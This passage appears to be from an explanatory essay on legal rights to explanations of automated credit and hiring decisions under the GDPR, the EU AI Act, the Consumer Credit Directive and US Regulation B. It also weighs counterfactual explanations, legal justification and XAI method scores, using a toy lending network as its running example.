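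On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The court compared translations of "meaningful", some of which are closer to "useful" and others to "important", and decided that the information must be all of these. It also reasoned that people must understand the reasons for such a decision to properly use their right, under another article of the GDPR, to contest it.

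The court concluded that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A firm must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

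The lender's eleven numbers would probably fail this test for applicant 000, and so would the derivation that h1 and h2 are both 0. A better answer would be: "We used your income, debt and repayment history. We refuse anyone without a steady income. You would have got the loan with a steady income and either low debt or a clean history." This combines a sufficient reason with two counterfactuals, and a person can read it in a few seconds.

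The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible account of credit scoring in general would not be enough, and the court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the result it sent CK and the one behind the refusal. But the court did not require the firm to give CK enough information to verify the explanation herself. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The court ruled that EU law does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access in such cases.

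### Four rules and the explanations they require

The GDPR right covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a model's help. For systems on a list of high-risk uses, it entitles an affected person to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". An amendment in July 2026 complicated the article's starting date by postponing many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European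 Union, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in fields such as employment and education.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date set by the amended *Article 113*, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. However, the provisions that classify these systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A firm could therefore argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use the right before then.

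Article 86 may not cover borrowers. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, but the article applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive does. The directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026, through the national laws that implement them. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. Górski points out that the directive's threshold is lower than the GDPR's, because the automated processing only has to be "involved".

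In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to send an *adverse-action notice* that either states the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to ask for them. "You did not reach the required score" is not specific enough. But the official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

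| Rule | What the person can find out | Closest notion of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | the procedure and principles actually applied to their data | a faithful summary of the rule, perhaps with counterfactuals |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | a short selection of causes, including any human ones |
| Consumer Credit Directive | the logic of the processing and its effects on the decision | the general rule and its effect in this case |
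| US Regulation B | the principal reasons for the refusal | attribution, without the numbers |

None of the four requires anyone to explain how a network works internally. The American rule comes closest to a method researchers would recognise, and it shares SHAP's problem with reference cases. The commentary accepts more than one way to pick the principal reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below either applicants who only just passed or all applicants.

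Suppose applicant 000 scores 0 on income, debt and history, and the lender compares them with the applicants who just reach the threshold, 101 and 110. Both of those applicants have a steady income, one has low debt and the other has a clean history, so their average scores are 1 for income and 1/2 for each of the other factors. Applicant 000 falls furthest short on income, so the notice gives income as the first reason. If the lender instead compares 000 with all eight kinds of applicant, the average is 1/2 for every factor and the three reasons tie. A notice based on either comparison would be lawful and accurate.

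### Contesting a decision with a counterfactual

The Court of Justice wanted explanations to help people contest decisions, and it suggested counterfactuals. Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, published in August 2026, argues that counterfactuals are often poorly suited to that purpose.

Contestability can be defined as giving a person information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, not prove that the decision was wrong. *Recourse*, by contrast, means finding out how to get a better decision next time. A lender, for example, has little reason to mislead someone who wants recourse, since that person assumes the model was right. But the lender may prefer that nobody finds the mistake suspected by someone who contests a decision.

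Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. For example, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs by software that took personality tests into account. If he would have got an interview with a better test result, that would help him argue that he was discriminated against, but he would still have to show that his disorder affected his result and did not matter for the work.

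But the useful counterfactual is seldom the one a program would select. Suppose an employer rejects Kenji, and the smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience. It may also be true that he would have got the job if he were white. Kenji can work towards gaining the experience, but the second fact gives him grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote note that the features people can change and the features a decision must not depend on tend not to overlap, so one counterfactual is unlikely to serve both purposes.

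Even a single complaint may require several counterfactual explanations. For example, a woman who isn't white might have received a different result only if she were both white and a man. Someone who wants to rule out discrimination therefore has to check every combination of the suspect features, which means 7 combinations for three features and 1,023 for ten.

Counterfactuals are worse at revealing faulty data. Suppose an applicant to our lender has a steady income, low debt and a blemished history, so that the correct code is 110, but a clerk records the debt as high. The network receives 100 and refuses. Two single changes would reverse this refusal:

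- With low debt, the applicant would have got the loan.
- With a clean history, the applicant would have got the loan.

An applicant who receives the first explanation will object that their debt is low, which reveals the mistake, but one who receives the second will learn nothing about the debt and will probably blame the missed payments. Both explanations are true of the network and equally close to the recorded application, so which one the applicant gets is a matter of luck. If the lender showed the applicant the record, the applicant would see the error at once. Huang and Grote recommend this remedy for input errors, and the Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out that another part of Article 15 already gives people access to their data so that they can check it.

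Faulty computation is harder to catch, because the applicant's record may be correct. Suppose a programmer types the network's threshold as 2 instead of 1. The lender now refuses applicant 110, whose total is 1. The counterfactual explanation is that a clean history would have been enough, which is true because applicant 111, who differs only in having one, has a total of 2. The explanation also sounds like a strict but sensible policy, so the applicant can't tell that anything went wrong without knowing which policy the lender intended.

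A model can also be generally accurate and wrong about one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets can lead to a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual does help him, because it reveals a pattern that doesn't apply to him. But he has to know a good deal of medicine to recognize this.

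### Letting people ask their own questions

To fix this, Huang and Grote propose letting people choose the counterfactuals themselves and try several. Kenji could ask about race, and the applicant with the wrongly recorded debt could ask about debt. This would make it harder for organisations to offer only the explanations that suit them. Because most people won't know what to ask, the proposal includes case workers with legal and statistical knowledge, whose role would be like that of a doctor taking a patient's history.

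The decision-maker would have to limit the number of questions, since each answer reveals something about the model and perhaps about the people in its training data. In our lender example, applicant 000 already knows one row of the table and could learn the other seven by asking seven questions. A real model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to ask about them all, but people can pool their answers or use them to build a good imitation of the model.

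Huang and Grote admit that case workers cost money and that people who understand a model can game it. They offer the scheme as one form of support and do not claim that the law should require exactly this. The scheme would have helped with the wrongly recorded debt, but it would not expose the mistyped threshold. An applicant could ask any number of questions and still get a consistent account of a lender that approves only applicants with three favourable answers.

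### Justification instead of explanation

The lender would discover the mistyped threshold if it had to justify the refusal under its own policy. An employee who tried to write down why an applicant with a steady income and low debt didn't qualify would find that the applicant did qualify. Górski argues for a similar requirement. He considers the right to an explanation a "regulatory fiction" if it produces only technical explanations, and thinks the law should also require a legal justification.

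Górski compares the lender to a judge. People expect a judge to explain a verdict with the facts of the case, the relevant law, and an argument that leads from these to the result, not with an account of the firing neurons or wandering thoughts that preceded it. A judge also can't justify a ruling just by saying that an expert witness had decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials treated families as suspected fraudsters because "computer said so".

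He also draws on studies of how lawyers react to XAI methods. Lawyers are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, but the software showed them passages with fragments highlighted, and they weren't sure what to make of these.

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, suggest a form such reasons could take. They describe systems that represent a past case as one rule for each side, both open to exceptions, and a third rule that settles which prevails. For applicant 101, one rule might favour approval because of the steady income and clean history, while another favours refusal because of the high debt. If the lender refused, the applicant could dispute a fact, a rule or the priority between the rules, which is much more than a bare list of factors would let them dispute.

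However, a lender could write a respectable argument for a refusal that its network had based on something else, such as a stand-in for race. The applicant would then answer the argument without addressing the real cause. Górski accepts that reasons given afterwards differ from what led to the decision, but he treats this as normal because the same is true of judges. He also thinks language models could write the justifications, perhaps with a layer of explicit rules to keep them accurate. Such a model could write a fluent defence of almost any refusal, including the one caused by the mistyped threshold.

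The Court of Justice guards against this by requiring an account of what the firm "actually applied". A person who wants to contest a decision needs both that account and a justification, because a mistake often becomes visible only when the two are compared. For example, neither the faithful explanation "we require three favourable answers" nor the policy "we require a steady income and one other favourable answer" looks wrong on its own, but comparing them reveals that the firm did not apply its policy.

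### Scoring common methods against the AI Act

Firms that have to comply with these rules will mostly use existing software. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten widely used methods for this purpose. They first decided which properties each part of the Act requires. They took Article 86 to require an explanation that cites only the factors that mattered, omits none of them, stays stable when the input changes slightly, resists manipulation to some extent, and is short. They then rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property and averaged the results into a score between 0 and 1. The table gives scores for four of the methods, calculated from the paper's ratings and formula.

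| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Counterfactuals score lower mainly because the search for them can return different results each time it runs. The ranking within each property stayed the same when Sovrano and colleagues varied the weight of the legal requirements by up to 0.2.

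The ratings are less exact than their decimals make them look. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers changed every one after consulting the literature. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. They also gave SHAP full marks for faithfulness, which is generous given the theorem that such attributions can fail to predict how a change in the input would affect the output.

The score does not measure whether a person could use the explanation to object. SHAP ranks first, although its largest attribution for applicant 000 points to a change that would not reverse the refusal. The scheme also treats completeness as unnecessary for Article 86, even though an incomplete explanation may omit the factor that the lender got wrong. To find out which explanations help people object, researchers could plant errors in the data or the software, give each of a group of real applicants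 one type of explanation, and count how many errors they find.

### Should machines have to explain more than officials do?

Some philosophers think that rules like these already expect too much. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues object to a double standard, under which a machine must reveal its inner workings while an official need only give reasons. Their argument has roughly these premises:

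1. Officials explain their decisions by citing considerations and aims, and nobody asks what happened in their brains.
2. Even those reasons are often incomplete or mistaken.
3. People nonetheless accept them as a basis for judging a decision and appealing against it.
4. An explanation of a machine's decision has the same purpose, so it should be at the same level.

The experiments on human self-report strongly support the second premise. An official who turns down an applicant may well know as little about what caused that decision as the stocking shoppers knew about what caused their choices.

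But the same evidence weakens the third premise. If officials' reasons often miss what influenced them, perhaps people shouldn't accept those reasons so readily. The experiments show that the human standard guarantees little, so it may not be good enough for either officials or machines. Institutions already act on this to some extent. For example, researchers who suspect employers of discrimination send them pairs of applications that differ only in, say, the name, and compare the replies rather than relying on what the employers say.

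In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard under which algorithms should be more transparent than people in some kinds of situation. They discuss automated transport. If a self-driving car hits someone, "it believed the road was clear" may be a good explanation of the kind Zerilli and colleagues have in mind, but engineers need to know what in the design led to that mistake. Günther and Kasirzadeh's conclusion requires both that the kind of reasons people give are sometimes inadequate and that a fuller explanation can be obtained from a machine.

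The first of these is well supported. People understand each other's reasons partly because they share enough background to fill in the gaps. They share no such background with a neural network, so few would have guessed that one image classifier relied on a copyright tag and another on snow before someone examined them.

The second premise is only partly true. Anyone with access to a model can run the same case again with one fact changed, which is impossible with an official who remembers the first case. Researchers approximate this test on people by sending out pairs of job applications that differ in one fact, but on a model the test is easy and exact. However, researchers still can't fully explain the mechanism behind most outputs of a large language model, so a law that required such an explanation for every decision would often be impossible to follow.

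A faulty model can also harm more people than an official with a hidden bias, because it can make the same mistake across a whole country rather than in one office. Prajescu and Confalonieri report that the model in the Dutch benefits scandal was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality. The larger scale is a good reason to test models more strictly than individual officials, but it doesn't show that each affected person needs a longer explanation.

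The two sides disagree more about what investigators should be able to find out than about what to tell the applicant. Zerilli and colleagues are right that a few considerations would help applicant 000 more than the network's internal workings would, and the Court of Justice reached much the same view about formulas. But the court also required the explanation to describe what was actually applied. Many sincere human explanations would fail that requirement, so it is a kind of double standard. It is easier to defend than a demand for more detail, because an organisation can check its explanation of a model by changing the input and running the model again.

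Often an official makes the decision with a model's help. Article 86 entitles the affected person to an explanation of the main elements of such a decision, so part of the explanation depends on the official's account of their own reasons. A loan officer might honestly report that they looked at the pay slips and reached their own view, unaware that the model's score had swayed them, and nobody can check that account by rerunning the model.
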